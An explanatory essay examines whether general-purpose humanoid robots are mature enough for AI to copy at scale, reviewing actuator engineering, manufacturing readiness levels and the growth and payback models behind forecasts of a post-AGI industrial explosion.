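# Are general-purpose robots a mature design that AI could simply copy?

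## What does it mean to copy a robot, and when is a design mature?

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different physical tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically built or programmed for. Most companies now trying to build one have chosen a humanoid, a roughly human-shaped robot that usually has two legs, two arms and hands. Industrial arms are older and far more common. They are fixed, jointed robots that repeat programmed motions, and they have worked in factories since the 1960s.

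General-purpose robots matter to a recent argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to an industrial explosion. AGI here means an AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and an industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical output once machines can make more machines without human labour. AGI would make cognitive work cheap, but something would still have to weld, wire, carry and repair. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, allows that AI could first raise output perhaps tenfold just by directing human workers better. After that, the supply of human manual labour limits growth, which continues only if machines take over the manual work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts the doubling time of a fully automated economy's output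 at roughly a year, and the summary in AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder* adds "no further breakthroughs required". If that is right, building the robots is a matter of copying an existing design. If the design is unfinished, engineers or AI would have to complete it first, which could take much longer than a year.

### What copies what

Forethought thinks individual robots probably won't be able to build copies of themselves. More plausibly, a set of factories would copy itself as a whole, with machines making parts for other machines until the set has produced a second set. A humanoid in such a network might load a lathe that cuts gear blanks. It would never make its own camera chips, and it wouldn't need to as long as another machine in the network did. The share of its own parts, materials and upkeep that a group of machines can supply without outside help is called its closure.

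Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, draw the distinction that matters here in mathematical form. In what they call direct growth, the number of robots *X* rises at a rate that doesn't depend on how many robots already exist. In replicative growth, existing robots help to make new ones, so the rate is proportional to *X*. Leaving out a feedback term that the model attaches to both, the equations are

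d*X*/d*t* = *q* (direct) and d*X*/d*t* = *rX* (replicative).

Direct growth is linear, because a plant that ships 1,000 robots this year will ship 1,000 next year unless someone builds another plant. Replicative growth is exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/*r*, where *r* is the continuous growth rate. At a rate of 0.69 a year, the stock of robots doubles every year. Zaccone and colleagues class today's humanoid manufacturing as direct, since no existing humanoid has to do anything for the next one to be built, and they treat replicative growth as hypothetical. An industrial explosion would be replicative growth, so a company that builds a great many robots with human workers hasn't started one.

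### The parts of a general-purpose robot

In its draft vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Most of the mechanical difficulty is in the actuators. An actuator is the motor, gearing and sensors that move one joint. Electric motors spin fast with little force, but joints need to move slowly with more force, so each motor drives its joint through a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force.

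Three types of reducer dominate, according to *Influences of different parameters on selected properties of gears for robot-like systems*. In a planetary gearbox, small gears circle a central one. In a cycloidal drive, a lobed disc wobbles inside a ring. In a strain-wave drive, often sold as a harmonic drive, a thin flexible gear deforms as it turns against a rigid one. A reducer with gear ratio *N* divides the motor's speed by *N* and multiplies its torque, or turning force, by nearly *N*, with some lost to friction. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) stresses that it also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by *N*², so a ratio of 10 multiplies the inertia by 100 and a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. This hardly matters for an arm that welds in a fenced cell, but it matters a lot for a robot that has to feel its way into a socket or stay upright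 after a shove, because a joint with high inertia and friction responds badly to contact.

Humanoid builders have approached this problem in different ways. Many use strain-wave drives for their high ratios and lack of play between the teeth, as *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) explains, but then add torque sensors because the gearing is inefficient. Others use "quasi-direct drive", a strong motor with a low ratio of roughly 5 to 15, which makes contact easier to control but, as Sunbeam notes, requires a larger motor and produces more heat.

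Hands make the problem harder because each finger needs several joints in very little space. Engineers count joint motions as degrees of freedom. Sunbeam lists 110 for the human body, 68 of them in the fingers and toes. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) separates a hand's total degrees of freedom from its active ones, which the robot can control independently. The two numbers can differ widely because many fingers have joints that only follow other joints. The survey also treats maintainability as a basic property of a hand, alongside its motors, joints and sensors.

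Atlas, a humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics, is an example of a complete machine. The company's *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists 56 degrees of freedom, cameras with a 360-degree view, touch sensors in the fingers and palm, and a battery that lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting. The robot changes its own battery in three minutes. It can work autonomously, take commands from a tablet, or be controlled remotely by a person wearing a virtual-reality headset, which is called teleoperation.

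When no person is steering a robot, it is controlled by a policy, a trained model that turns what the robot senses into movements. The policy is also the biggest difference between a general-purpose robot and an industrial arm. An arm follows what ISO calls a task program, instructions that a programmer prepares for one specific task. The ISO standard calls the industrial robot "multipurpose", and the same arm can indeed weld this year and stack boxes next year, but somebody has to write the new program, fit a different tool and arrange the workplace around it. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, writes in *Humanoid Robots* that humanoids should suit complex tasks that current robots struggle with under traditional programming.

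A robot's policy is software, so it is easier to copy than the robot's body. Boston Dynamics (2026) promises that once one Atlas has learned a task, every Atlas can have it. Each additional body requires motors, gears, battery cells and labour. People who speak loosely of "copying robots" tend to treat the body as if it were as easy to copy as the policy. Copying a policy also preserves its error rate, so one that drops one part in fifty will do so on every robot that receives it.

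Definitions of a humanoid differ. ISO requires a body, head and limbs, "looking and moving like a human", and moving includes travel on lower limbs. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) defines a humanoid by its ability to use human-scale doors, stairs, furniture and tools, and it allows four classes of body, including a fixed upper body and an upper body on wheels. The wheeled version is a mobile manipulator (one or more robot arms on a wheeled or legged base) and would not count as a humanoid under ISO's wording.

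### Five tests of a mature design

A mature design is one that does its job, has a known working life and cost, and can go into repeated production through an existing chain of suppliers. That breaks down into five tests:

1. The machine does the job, at the speed and quality the job demands, with few interventions. (An intervention is an occasion on which a person must step in to correct, reset or rescue the robot.)
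2. Its makers know how long it lasts. That includes its mean time between failures, the average operating hours between breakdowns of a repairable machine, as well as the age at which repair stops being worthwhile.
3. They know what it costs to build and run. With the value of its work, this gives the payback time, or how long the robot must work before that value equals the cost of building it.
4. Suppliers exist for every part.
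5. The design has stopped changing in basic ways.

Engineers can disagree about whether a design is "known" or "exists", so it helps to borrow a scale from defense procurement. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *DOD Can Achieve Better Outcomes* (2010) that weapons programs ran up billions of dollars in extra costs as they moved from development to production. The programs had working prototypes but had not found out early whether factories could make the weapons. A joint group from the Defense Department and industry therefore designed manufacturing readiness levels, which run from 1 to 10. MITRE's *Manufacturing Readiness Level (MRL)* (2025) summarizes them as a measure of whether a system can be produced at the relevant cost, scale and schedule.

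The Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* places prototypes built under realistic factory conditions at levels 5 to 7. Maturity begins at level 8, when a pilot production line has run, the detailed design is essentially complete, the supply chain is stable, and the cost model is based on actual data. At level 9, the maker has achieved low-rate production and met its cost targets, and tests have proven the major design features. At level 10, the maker has reached full-rate production, unit costs are on target, and the few design changes mostly concern quality or cost. A companion scale for technology has nine levels, the last of which is a system proven through successful operations.

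Level 10 covers the tests of cost, suppliers and stable design almost word for word. It is weaker on working life. Under the definitions, products must meet their reliability requirements, but each program sets its own, and some weapons need to work only once. A robot that has to earn back its cost and then help build others needs a working life specified in hours or years, so the working-life test is separate.

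GAO found that leading commercial firms set a stricter standard for starting production than the proposed military criteria did. They first wanted critical processes to be repeatable and to produce parts consistently within quality standards. The commercial rule is better for copying, because a replicating network that starts with an erratic process makes scrap during its early doublings.

Readiness levels grade a single product, while the idea of a dominant design applies to a whole industry. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes three phases, from a scheme he and William Abernathy published in 1978. A new product begins in a fluid phase, when rival firms try different designs, nobody is sure which qualities matter, and the goods are often "crude, expensive, and unreliable". In the transitional phase, at least one design becomes stable enough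 to sell in volume. Once a dominant design has become the standard, the industry enters the specific phase, in which firms use special-purpose machinery, link product and process tightly, and compete on price. Murmann and Frenken (2006), reviewing the later literature, describe the central idea as a shift of research effort from the product to the process of making it.

Ford went through the sequence quickly. In Utterback's account, the company developed and sold five different engines between 1905 and 1909, with two to six cylinders, from a plant run much like a craft workshop. Then it settled on the Model T, and within 15 years it was making 2 million engines of that design a year. Light bulbs took longer. The main inventions were in place by 1909, and from then until 1955 the price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to $0.20, while the direct labour in each fell from 3 minutes to 0.18 minutes.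 In both cases, most of the volume and most of the fall in price came after the basic design stopped changing, because it was only then profitable to build machinery that could make just one product.

To copy robots, an AI strictly needs only one design that works, not one that dominates the industry. A single firm could stop changing a good design while its rivals were still experimenting. Agreement across an industry is still evidence that a design is mature, since engineers rarely keep trying basic alternatives when one has plainly won. It also creates suppliers who make the same part for everyone. A dominant design can be useful without being permanent. The DC-3 airliner served airlines well and set the pattern for commercial aircraft from 1936 until the jets of the 1950s.

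### Four activities that "copying" can mean

In the plain sense, copying means making more of a proven product. In 1920, Ford already had the drawings, tools and suppliers, and needed mostly capital, materials and time to make more cars. Forecasts that treat robots as something to multiply assume this kind of copying.

To an outsider, scaling up a prototype looks like copying a design, and it is the stage at which the weapons programs ran into serious trouble. The machine works, but no production line yet makes it at the intended rate and price, and building the line usually forces changes in the machine. Boston Dynamics was at this stage in January 2026, when it announced the product version of Atlas. It had cut the number of unique parts and chosen components to suit car-industry suppliers. The commentary *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* counts only two distinct actuator types in the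 robot, which should make it much easier to produce. But the company and its actuator supplier, Hyundai Mobis, had yet to build the supply chain together, and the spec sheet gives neither a price nor a working life.

Adapting a known machine means keeping a proven core and changing its setting or some of its parts, as when an engineer bolts an industrial arm to a wheeled base. The arm's track record still applies to the arm, but it doesn't cover the combination. The base may flex or stop slightly out of place, so an arm that used to work from an exactly known position now needs sensors to correct for the difference. Engineers have to repeat some tests, but far fewer than a new machine would need.

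If no existing machine does the job, someone has to invent one, and nobody can say in advance how many attempts that will take. Ford needed five engines even though it knew it was building a car.

One robot can involve all four at once: bought-in cameras, an adapted arm, a prototype leg and a hand that nobody has yet got right. Each part therefore has to be judged separately, and how soon anyone can copy the whole robot depends on the least mature part that the job requires.

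### The industrial arm as a machine that passes

The industrial arm does its job of repeating programmed motions in a prepared workplace, including for welding, cutting, packaging and stacking. IFR's *Industrial Robots* reports almost 55,000 new collaborative robots (arms designed to work near people) in 2022, or 9.9% of installations, which implies about 550,000 new industrial robots that year. Buyers can get standard work cells for standard jobs, so they can price a purchase in advance.

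The evidence on how long robots last is decent but limited. The cost calculator accompanying *How Human Does a Humanoid Robot Need to Look?*, from the North American automation trade association A3, assumes that a robot system lasts 20 years. This is a planning assumption, not a measurement, but a trade association would be unlikely to give factory owners a figure they knew from experience to be badly wrong. Engineers also know how the gearboxes wear out, from pitted teeth to worn bearings, and can detect this wear from vibration.

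The design has settled as well. López García, Crispel and colleagues (2020) find in *Compact Gearboxes for Modern Robotics* that most industrial robots use the same two reducer types, cycloidal and strain-wave. *Fault Diagnosing of Cycloidal Gear Reducer Using Statistical Features of Vibration Signal* reports cycloidal drives in about 75% of the joints and strain-wave drives in about 20%. Both types have established suppliers, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* identifies high-precision reducers as the main component that would hold back a rapid expansion of humanoid output.

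So the arm passes all five tests for a narrow job, with a small reservation about the 20 years. ISO's vocabulary separately defines the task programmer, who prepares the arm's instructions, and the operator, who starts, monitors and stops it. Both are people. Other people keep the cell supplied, clear its jams and replace its worn gearboxes. A general-purpose robot would have to do that work too before a factory could run without them.

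## Which forecasts of fast industrial growth assume a robot that already works?

Forecasts of an industrial explosion all include a step at which machines become able to do manual work. In some forecasts this step is an explicit supposition, and in others it is a price or a row added to a table of industries. The arithmetic that follows is fairly simple and mostly sound, so much of a forecast's reliability depends on what that step assumes.

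### How soon a robot would pay for itself

The shortest calculation estimates a robot's payback time. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar introduce it with a scenario they call unrealistic, in which self-replicating humanoids "drop from the sky tomorrow". These robots perform every physical task as well as a human and cost the same as existing robots. AI systems direct them as well as the most productive human workers, and they build more robots without human help.

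A manual labourer in the US earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because the robot works day and night, and by two because it is more productive than the average worker, which gives $240,000 a year. They put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000, so the robot pays for itself in about five months.

In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make nearly the same calculation. Their robot also costs $100,000. It replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year, and its work is worth five times that salary, mainly because it runs almost around the clock. After $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation, it brings in $225,000 a year and covers its cost in a little over five months. Binder calculates a payback time of only six weeks for a robot that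 costs $30,000 and does $30 of work an hour, every hour of the year.

All three calculations combine the price of one machine with the work of another. Humanoids did cost something like $100,000 in 2025, but they couldn't do $240,000 of work a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves write that general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Binder's price is also a forecast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and expects mass production to lower the cost because the bodies use much the same materials and electronics as cars. We can't tell from the price of current robots whether one that could do the work would cost $30,000, $100,000 or more.

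Davidson and Hadshar don't treat five months as a realistic doubling time. The $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, because makers spread the cost of buildings and machines over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, each doubling soon needs a new set of factories, and the factory charge per robot rises tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, the charge rises only fivefold, and a robot earns almost five times what it would in five months. Building factories faster also costs more, and doubling the robots in five months would mean building them in weeks instead of the normal one to two years.

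These two corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less by assuming that half the cost of making a robot currently pays for human cognitive work that AI could do cheaply.

Forethought's note presents this figure as tentative and the analysis as rough. The main text has robots doubling in about a year, but the appendix closes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". In a comment on the forum version, one of the authors adds that the analysis implicitly assumes that all output goes into making more machines. People and governments now consume about 80% of output, and if that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

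### How fast factories could copy themselves

Robots can't multiply without factories, mines and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar therefore put more weight on a second method, which estimates how quickly industrial capital as a whole could reproduce itself. They divide the value of a factory's buildings and machines by the value it adds in a year. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion a year could in principle reproduce itself in one year. If it added $0.5 billion a year, it would need two years.

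For US manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar compare $5.4 trillion of physical capital with $2.6 trillion of value added. (The note prints both figures as billions, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) This implies a doubling time of about two years, and long construction times would add a little. The calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset the cost of the robots that replace workers. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, again giving roughly a year or less.

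MacAskill and Moorhouse give a slower example. They imagine automated factories that could double in number in two years if all of them made more factories. If only three-quarters do, the stock grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

The calculation from the manufacturing data implicitly assumes a working robot, though it doesn't include a humanoid. The $2.6 trillion is the value American plants added with people running them. Applying the same ratio to an automated economy assumes that machines can replace those people without lowering output or adding much to the stock of capital.

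Binder develops the same idea in far more detail. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with pointing them to the approach, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Binder's method covers 398 sectors and uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other.

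1. Find what each sector uses up. In a matrix *A*, each entry is the dollars of one good, such as steel, that go into a dollar of another, such as cars.
2. Find what each sector must own. A matrix *B* holds the dollars of each capital good that a sector needs per dollar of yearly output.
3. Find what wears out. A matrix *D* holds the yearly replacement of that capital, again per dollar of output.
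4. Suppose that nobody consumes or exports anything. If *x* lists the output of every sector, all of it then goes into inputs, replacements or new capital:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* d*x*/d*t*

5. Look for a path on which every sector grows at the same rate *g*, so that the proportions between sectors, *v*, stay fixed. The equation becomes

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gBv*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Only one value of *g* allows every sector to have a positive size. Binder calls it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, and it is the fastest growth that the economy can sustain with those production methods.

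With a single sector, the last equation reduces to *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*. For example, if each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 80 cents of capital, the remaining 40 cents can all become new capital. Then *g* is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 a year, and output doubles in about 1.4 years.

The model so far treats labour as free. To include its cost, Binder adds two sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that sells computing. A $30,000 body replaces about four full-time workers who would cost $70,000 a year each, so a sector must own about ten cents' worth of robot for every dollar it spends on physical labour in a year. The 2017 tables contain no industry that makes such robots, so Binder builds one from 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, and gives it the plant of a car factory. This seems a reasonable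 guess at what a humanoid is made of. The robot's ability to do the work of four people is a separate assumption, and the tables contain no evidence for or against it.

The doubling times below, in years, follow from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it. "Emergency" means wartime-style, round-the-clock staffing with normal maintenance. The last column allows no downtime.

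| | Current use of plants | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing at their central cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives nine months to 1.2 years before consumption. Delays matter a lot at these speeds because, at a growth rate of 0.8 a year, capital tied up in a two-year construction project misses more than one doubling of output.

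The estimate is fairly robust to changes in the data. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 countries, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures are faulty. The remaining growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the US at 0.54. Fuel is a bigger problem than ore, because there isn't enough oil to build much more than one more copy of today's capital stock. An economy run entirely on solar power and batteries, at the costs projected for 2030, would double in about a year and a half under emergency staffing.

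Robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. That is why a tenfold rise in the cost of both robots and computing lengthens the doubling time only from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current use. But the calculation assumes that robots can do the job, and it has no setting for robots that do it badly.

Binder holds technology fixed, so the growth rate stays constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to rise, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Based on other sectors, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, though they admit they have no reliable data for robots. A cost curve of this sort starts from a product that somebody already makes, so it can show how fast a working robot would get cheaper but not how soon a robot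 would work.

### How long the changeover would take

A one-year doubling time applies to an economy already made up largely of construction, machinery and metals. Consumer goods and services make up a far larger share of today's US economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how long it would take today's economy to become the industrial one.

A simple version treats the automated economy as a separate sector with a capital stock *K*, which reinvests everything it makes. It also receives a share *s* of the ordinary economy's output *Y* each year:

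d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the automated sector starts from nothing and needs *k* dollars of capital per dollar of output, its output matches the ordinary economy's, doubling the total, after (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years. Because the investment share *s* is inside the logarithm, lowering it delays the doubling less than proportionally. Binder finds that investing 13% of GDP gives a first doubling in about five years, and investing 0.1% gives one in about twelve.

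The full version has 71 sectors and an imaginary planner who directs investment while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if plants are used as much as they are now, or 2.4 years under emergency staffing. The second doubling comes much sooner. Realistic delays and some growth in consumption lengthen the first doubling to roughly four or five years. The number of robots rises from near zero to more than 20 million by about the fourth year, and under emergency staffing to hundreds of millions by the eighth.

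Year zero in these results is the moment when machines can do the work. Binder introduces the simple version by supposing that "we suddenly gain the ability to automate human labor with physical capital", and acknowledges that the full version assumes "a mature automated economy from the start". Binder lists this among the simplifications that make the transition look too quick, but also lists one that makes it look too slow, because the economy may already be partly automated by the time AGI arrives.

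Converting existing factories might speed up robot production. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimated how many robots the world's car factories could make. They produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. Todd assumes that conversion would lose half of this capacity, leaving 67.5 billion kg, enough for about 840 million robots a year at 80 kg each. He rounds this to a billion and thinks the factories could reach it in perhaps under five years. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling, though Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make this two to ten times faster.

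Weight is a crude measure of how hard something is to manufacture. A commenter on the post objected that the factory itself is seldom the bottleneck, because production stops whenever any one of several tiers of suppliers runs short. The commenter added that cars tolerate loose fits, while a robot has many joints that need to be made to fine tolerances and then calibrated together. The commenter therefore considers surgical robots and chip-making equipment better comparisons than cars, and estimates that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years, but gives no calculation for that figure. The complaint about weight is still a good one, and it fits with Epoch AI's finding that precision reducers would hold back a rapid expansion. Todd had already allowed that a particular part, such as a sensor, might become the bottleneck, and had asked people who know manufacturing for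 help.

Binder's model also gives less reason for optimism about converting existing capital. Letting the planner dismantle and reuse that capital makes energy output double only a few months sooner at most, because much of it is housing and people still need what most of the rest produces. Todd's billion robots a year would require the world to stop making cars, whereas Binder's planner has to keep consumers supplied.

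All of this concerns how fast factories could build a robot once they had a design for it. Todd states this condition at the beginning: "If their algorithms and hardware advance enough to handle many physical human jobs". He thinks early robots will probably perform poorly, which would reduce demand.

### No new science, but a new product

Binder presents fixed technology as a conservative choice. It is conservative in leaving out better production methods, which would make growth faster. But the calculation still assumes at least one new technology, because no factory in 2017 could use a general-purpose robot that replaced its workers.

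Binder acknowledges this assumption more clearly in some places than in others. In the essay for AI Frontiers, Binder assumes "no additional new technologies". *The AI Industrial Explosion* more carefully excludes from its growth rates any technological improvement "beyond that required to automate human labor". Binder is clearest in a comment posted under the name djbinder, which explains that the calculation assumes the research and development needed to create AI and robotic workers "has been done".

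These statements are compatible if "no new technologies" means no new science. A humanoid is made of motors, gears, batteries and chips, which may well need no new discoveries. But a product can be unfinished even when all the science behind it is old. Ford's engineers needed no new physics for the Model T, yet they still went through five engines first. Binder's growth rates require someone to have already done the equivalent work for the robot, including finding out how long it lasts and who can supply its parts.

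Binder thinks that current robots may lack dexterity and intelligence, but that these problems would be "straightforwardly solvable" with advanced AI. The AI Frontiers essay argues that robots have lacked competent control rather than hardware. If so, a working robot would follow soon after AGI, and assuming that one already exists would introduce little error into the forecasts. But this is a judgment about engineering, which data on what industries buy from one another cannot support.

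MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI-driven research to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade and to produce better robots as part of that progress. They name control and cost as the main barriers. They expect further progress in AI to solve the control problem and mass production to make robots cheaper. If robot costs fell with cumulative production as solar panel costs have, a hundred-thousandfold increase in cumulative production would cut them by about 97.5%. They also expect that humans would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, which would make the start relatively gradual. Their payback footnote assumes a working robot, but their main argument relies on AI to develop one, and they give no separate estimate of how long that would take.

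None of these forecasts depends on a robot that can do everything. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a strong argument against the view that a few tasks that robots can't do would block growth altogether, but it weakens quickly as the human share of the work rises. If people still had to do half the work, output could only double by the same reasoning. The human share also has to include the hours people spend resetting, rescuing and repairing the robots.

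Most of the forecasters say that their claims are conditional. The scenario in which robots drop from the sky is explicitly hypothetical, and Todd states his condition with an "if". Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and adds "That may be right". The AI Frontiers essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, sounds less conditional, starting with its title, but it also concedes that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist.

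In September 2026, introducing a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He is right about the input-output model. It assumes that machines can replace workers, so it gives no evidence to someone who doubts that they can or soon will. The model is much more useful for arguing with people who accept full automation but still expect slow growth, because it gives them specific figures on ore, construction delays and investment to dispute.

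Binder responds to worries about delay by arguing that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption is "a rounding error" next to that uncertainty. This is reasonable for estimating the calendar date of the explosion, but not for estimating how long after AGI the first doubling would come. If the robot took eight years to finish, Binder's four years to the first doubling of energy output would roughly triple, and the input-output tables can't rule that out.

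## How good must a robot be before making more of them compounds?

A robot can be worth copying before it matches a skilled worker, but copying compounds only if the average robot contributes more than one new robot before it wears out.

Suppose each robot contributes *r* new robots a year and works for an average of *L* years. About 1/*L* of the robots then retire each year, so a stock of *X* robots changes at the rate

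d*X*/d*t* = (*r* − 1/*L*)*X*

The stock grows only if *r* exceeds 1/*L*, or equivalently if *rL* > 1. The product *rL* is the number of new robots that an average robot contributes over its working life. If *rL* is below one, the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

Because factories would copy themselves as a network, *r* is an average over all the robots in it. If 10 million robots produce 10 million new ones a year without human labour, *r* is 1. The 10 million includes robots that build new factories and power stations, so *r* is lower while the network is expanding.

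Zaccone and colleagues derive a more general version of this condition. In slightly simpler notation, their "production–feedback number" is

*P* = *rL* e^(*fa*)

where *a* is the number of robots in billions and *f* measures how the size of the stock affects each robot's productivity. The stock grows when *P* is above 1. If *f* is zero, *P* is simply *rL*. If *f* is positive, robots become more productive as their numbers rise, so a stock that is too small to sustain itself could do so above some critical size. For example, with *rL* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the critical size is about 2.2 billion robots. If *f* is negative, growth levels off at a finite number even if the first robots more than replaced themselves. Nobody can estimate *f* yet, because no robots produce robots on a scale that anyone could measure.

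A steep sales curve is poor evidence that *r* is above zero, as the same model shows. Zaccone and colleagues fit ordinary, human-run manufacturing to a scenario with about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050. Their equation includes a term proportional to the number of robots already in use, which represents the growth of the surrounding industry. This term makes the curve look partly replicative, but they stress that it doesn't imply that androids manufacture androids. They model production by robots separately and set it to zero in the baseline. To estimate *r*, someone would have to measure how much of the work of making robots is done by robots.

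### Working life and the speed of growth

Forethought estimates that automated infrastructure could copy itself about once a year, so *r* = 1 is a natural case to try. If robots last one year, every new robot replaces one that has just retired, and the stock doesn't grow. If they last five years, the stock grows at a rate of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 a year and doubles in (ln 2)/0.8 years, or about 10 months. The table gives doubling times for other combinations.

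| New robots per robot per year | 1-year life | 2-year life | 5-year life | 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 1 | no growth | 17 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | shrinks | no growth | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.2 | shrinks | shrinks | no growth | 6.9 years |

These figures assume that robots retire at a constant rate, whatever their age. If every robot lasted exactly five years, the doubling time at *r* = 1 would be a little over eight months, though the threshold would still be *rL* = 1. Zaccone and colleagues expect that many robots in early generations could fail soon after they enter service. For the same average life, these early failures would make growth slower than the figures suggest, because the robots that a machine helps to make in its first years have the longest time to multiply.

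A long life is worth less when growth is fast, so durability matters most for mediocre robots. At *r* = 1, robots that last one year produce no growth and robots that last five years double in number every 10 months, but another five years of life shortens the doubling time by only about one month. The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds something similar for capital in general, which is that a fast-growing economy should build cheaper equipment and accept that it wears out sooner. Suppose a ten-year robot allows *r* = 1, and a cheaper five-year version allows *r* = 1.25. The cheaper robot gives faster growth, at a rate of 1.05 against 0.9. If the same two robots allowed only *r* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.25, the durable one would give faster growth, at 0.1 against 0.05.

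Zaccone and colleagues also find that service life matters more than anything else they vary. They ran 4,096 combinations of five uncertain inputs and calculated how productive robots would have to be to outnumber people by 2100. The number of humanoids in 2025 hardly affected the required *r*. They only tried service lives of 5 to 20 years, so their results don't cover a robot that wears out in one or two.

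Their threshold is also much lower than the one an industrial explosion would require. In one example, robots last ten years and each contributes 0.13 new robots a year, or 1.3 over its life. That is enough for robots to match the human population by 2100, with human-run factories still adding robots too. But after retirements, the robots' own contribution would double the stock only every 23 years. To double it every year, each robot would have to contribute about 0.9 new robots a year if it lasted five years, or about 1.7 if it lasted one year.

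A robot's life in years also depends on how many hours a day it works. A robot good for 20,000 working hours would last ten years on ordinary 2,000-hour shifts but only 2.3 years around the clock. The depreciation figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that a machine ages at the same yearly rate however hard it works. Binder notes that equipment with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to its output, and that applying this to all capital would lower the growth rate by about 2.5 percentage points under round-the-clock emergency staffing. That correction is small for the whole economy but could matter a lot for robots, which consist largely of moving parts. *Fragile Robots, Economic Growth and Convergence* (Klarl, 2022) builds the trade-off into a growth model in which only the robots in use substitute for labour, and using them more raises the cost of wear.

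### From wages to payback

Few firms will know their robots' *r*, but most can estimate a payback time. If a robot costs *C* and replaces work that pays *w* an hour, then

payback in years = *C* / (8,760 *wsu* − *m*)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, *s* is the robot's speed compared with a person's, *u* is the share of all hours that it spends working, and *m* is its yearly running cost. Binder's six-week payback is the case in which both *s* and *u* equal 1 and *m* is zero.

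The table compares Binder's $30,000 robot with a $100,000 one that works at half speed for half the hours, and values a person's work at $30 an hour. In the last three rows, someone earning that wage supervises several robots. All five rows are illustrations, not measurements, and leave out the costs of electricity, repairs and financing.

| Robot | Value of work a year | Supervision a year | Payback |
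|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, full speed, all hours | $262,800 | none | 6 weeks |
| $100,000, half speed, half the hours | $65,700 | none | 18 months |
| The same, one person per ten robots | $65,700 | $26,280 | 30 months |
| The same, one person per five robots | $65,700 | $52,560 | 7.6 years |
| The same, one person per four robots | $65,700 | $65,700 | never |

The supervisor is on duty around the clock because different robots stop at different times. If all ten could work and stop together, supervision would cost half as much and the payback time would fall to about 23 months. Either way, the payback time rises steeply when each person supervises fewer robots. Going from ten robots per person to five triples it, and at four the robots never pay for themselves. A robot with a 30-month payback has to last well beyond 30 months to be worth buying.

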